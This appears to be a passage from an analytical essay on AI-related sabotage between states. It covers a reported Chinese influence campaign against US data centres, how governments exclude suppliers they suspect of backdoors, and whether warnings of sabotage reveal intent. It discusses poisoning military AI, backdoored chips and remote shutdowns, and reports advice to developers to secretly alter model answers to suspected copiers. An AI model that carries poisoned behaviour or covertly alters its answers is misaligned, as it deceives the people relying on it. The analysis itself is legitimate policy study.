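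Americans had plenty of their own reasons to object to data centres. Polls in 2026 found that anywhere from 32 to 71 per cent opposed them in their area. That range is too wide to show how opinion has changed, but a campaign that drew so little response cannot explain even the lowest figure. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) quotes a sceptic who points out that the governors of Texas and New York, who rarely agree, share some of the concerns. *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) quotes an analyst who says that English-language Chinese media often pick up stories already running in American media. Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute's representative conceded that communities have legitimate questions.

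According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese accounts posed as Texans in 2022 to stir up opposition to plants for processing rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. FDD considers the data centre campaign consistent with that operation. OpenAI likens the 2022 operation to the false claims about its own security, since both targeted private companies in industries that Beijing considers strategic. This precedent makes it plausible that Chinese operators will try again with data centres, perhaps more skilfully.

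The accusation has already had more visible effects than the campaign. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton warned in a letter that a foreign network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate American policy on data centres. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who is building a disputed data centre in Utah, used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute to claim that foreign influence was behind the opposition to it. Residents who worry about their electricity bills may now have to show that they are not repeating Chinese propaganda.

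### How suspicion excludes a supplier

A government usually needs proof to punish someone for sabotage, but it can stop buying from a supplier it merely distrusts. Suppose a foreign chip would save a ministry $10 million over a domestic one, and a working backdoor would cost it $500 million. The ministry should reject the chip if it thinks the chance of a backdoor is above 2 per cent. The supplier can hardly prove that the chance is lower, because inspectors who find nothing may have missed something.

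The Pentagon case made this kind of exclusion easier in the United States. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the government could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its plans. Governments choosing between foreign suppliers have even more freedom, since a foreign company often has no court to appeal to.

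Rejecting a rival's chips can harm a state in much the same way as sabotage. If the chips provided a quarter of its developers' effective effort and it had nothing to replace them with, the state would fall as far behind as the leader in the worked example, whose data had been corrupted. This would happen even if the rival supplying the chips had done nothing. That rival could also encourage the suspicion, for instance by talking openly about remote shutdowns, although its own chipmakers would lose the sales.

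Suspicion can also be useful to people who do not share it. It helps domestic chipmakers win customers, officials pressure a supplier in negotiations, and property developers dismiss their critics. An outside observer therefore cannot assume that a government believes its own warning.

In the long run, excluding foreign suppliers could make real sabotage more attractive. While two countries depend on the same chips, software and models, an attack on a common supplier also hurts the attacker. If suspicion leads each country to use only its own suppliers, either could sabotage the other's without harming itself. A country that makes this change is harder to attack through foreign products, but it loses the protection of sharing suppliers with its rival.

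### Whether fear of an attack reveals a willingness to carry one out

Some people think a government that warns of sabotage suspects others of what it would do itself. This is somewhat plausible, because officials whose own agencies have tampered with foreign equipment know that it can work, and may worry about it more than others do.

But a warning is useful evidence only if states willing to attack give such warnings more often than unwilling ones do. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state would sabotage a rival's AI. If 90 per cent of willing states and 80 per cent of unwilling ones would warn about such attacks, a warning should raise the estimate only to about 53 per cent. The two rates are probably close in practice, because any country that relies on foreign technology has a reason to worry about it. China's dependence on American chips can explain its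 concern about the H20, whatever its own plans are.

People's proposals and actions are much better evidence of a willingness to attack than their fears are. Major Aaron Conti, the army lawyer who argued for poisoning Chinese military AI, also warned that American systems were vulnerable to the same attack. Only the proposal shows a willingness to attack, because someone who opposed the idea could have written the same warning. The Chinese security ministry's notice about poisoned data contains no such proposal.

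A state that mistakes its rival's fear of sabotage for a plan to commit it may prepare an attack of its own, which would give the rival good reason to be afraid. Something like this may already be happening with American technology. In July 2025, the case that China's internet regulator, the CAC, made against Nvidia's H20 chip rested on a proposed US law and claims by unnamed experts. Since September 2026, Chinese officials who want to keep out American AI have been able to quote three US security agencies, which advised developers to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected Chinese copiers.
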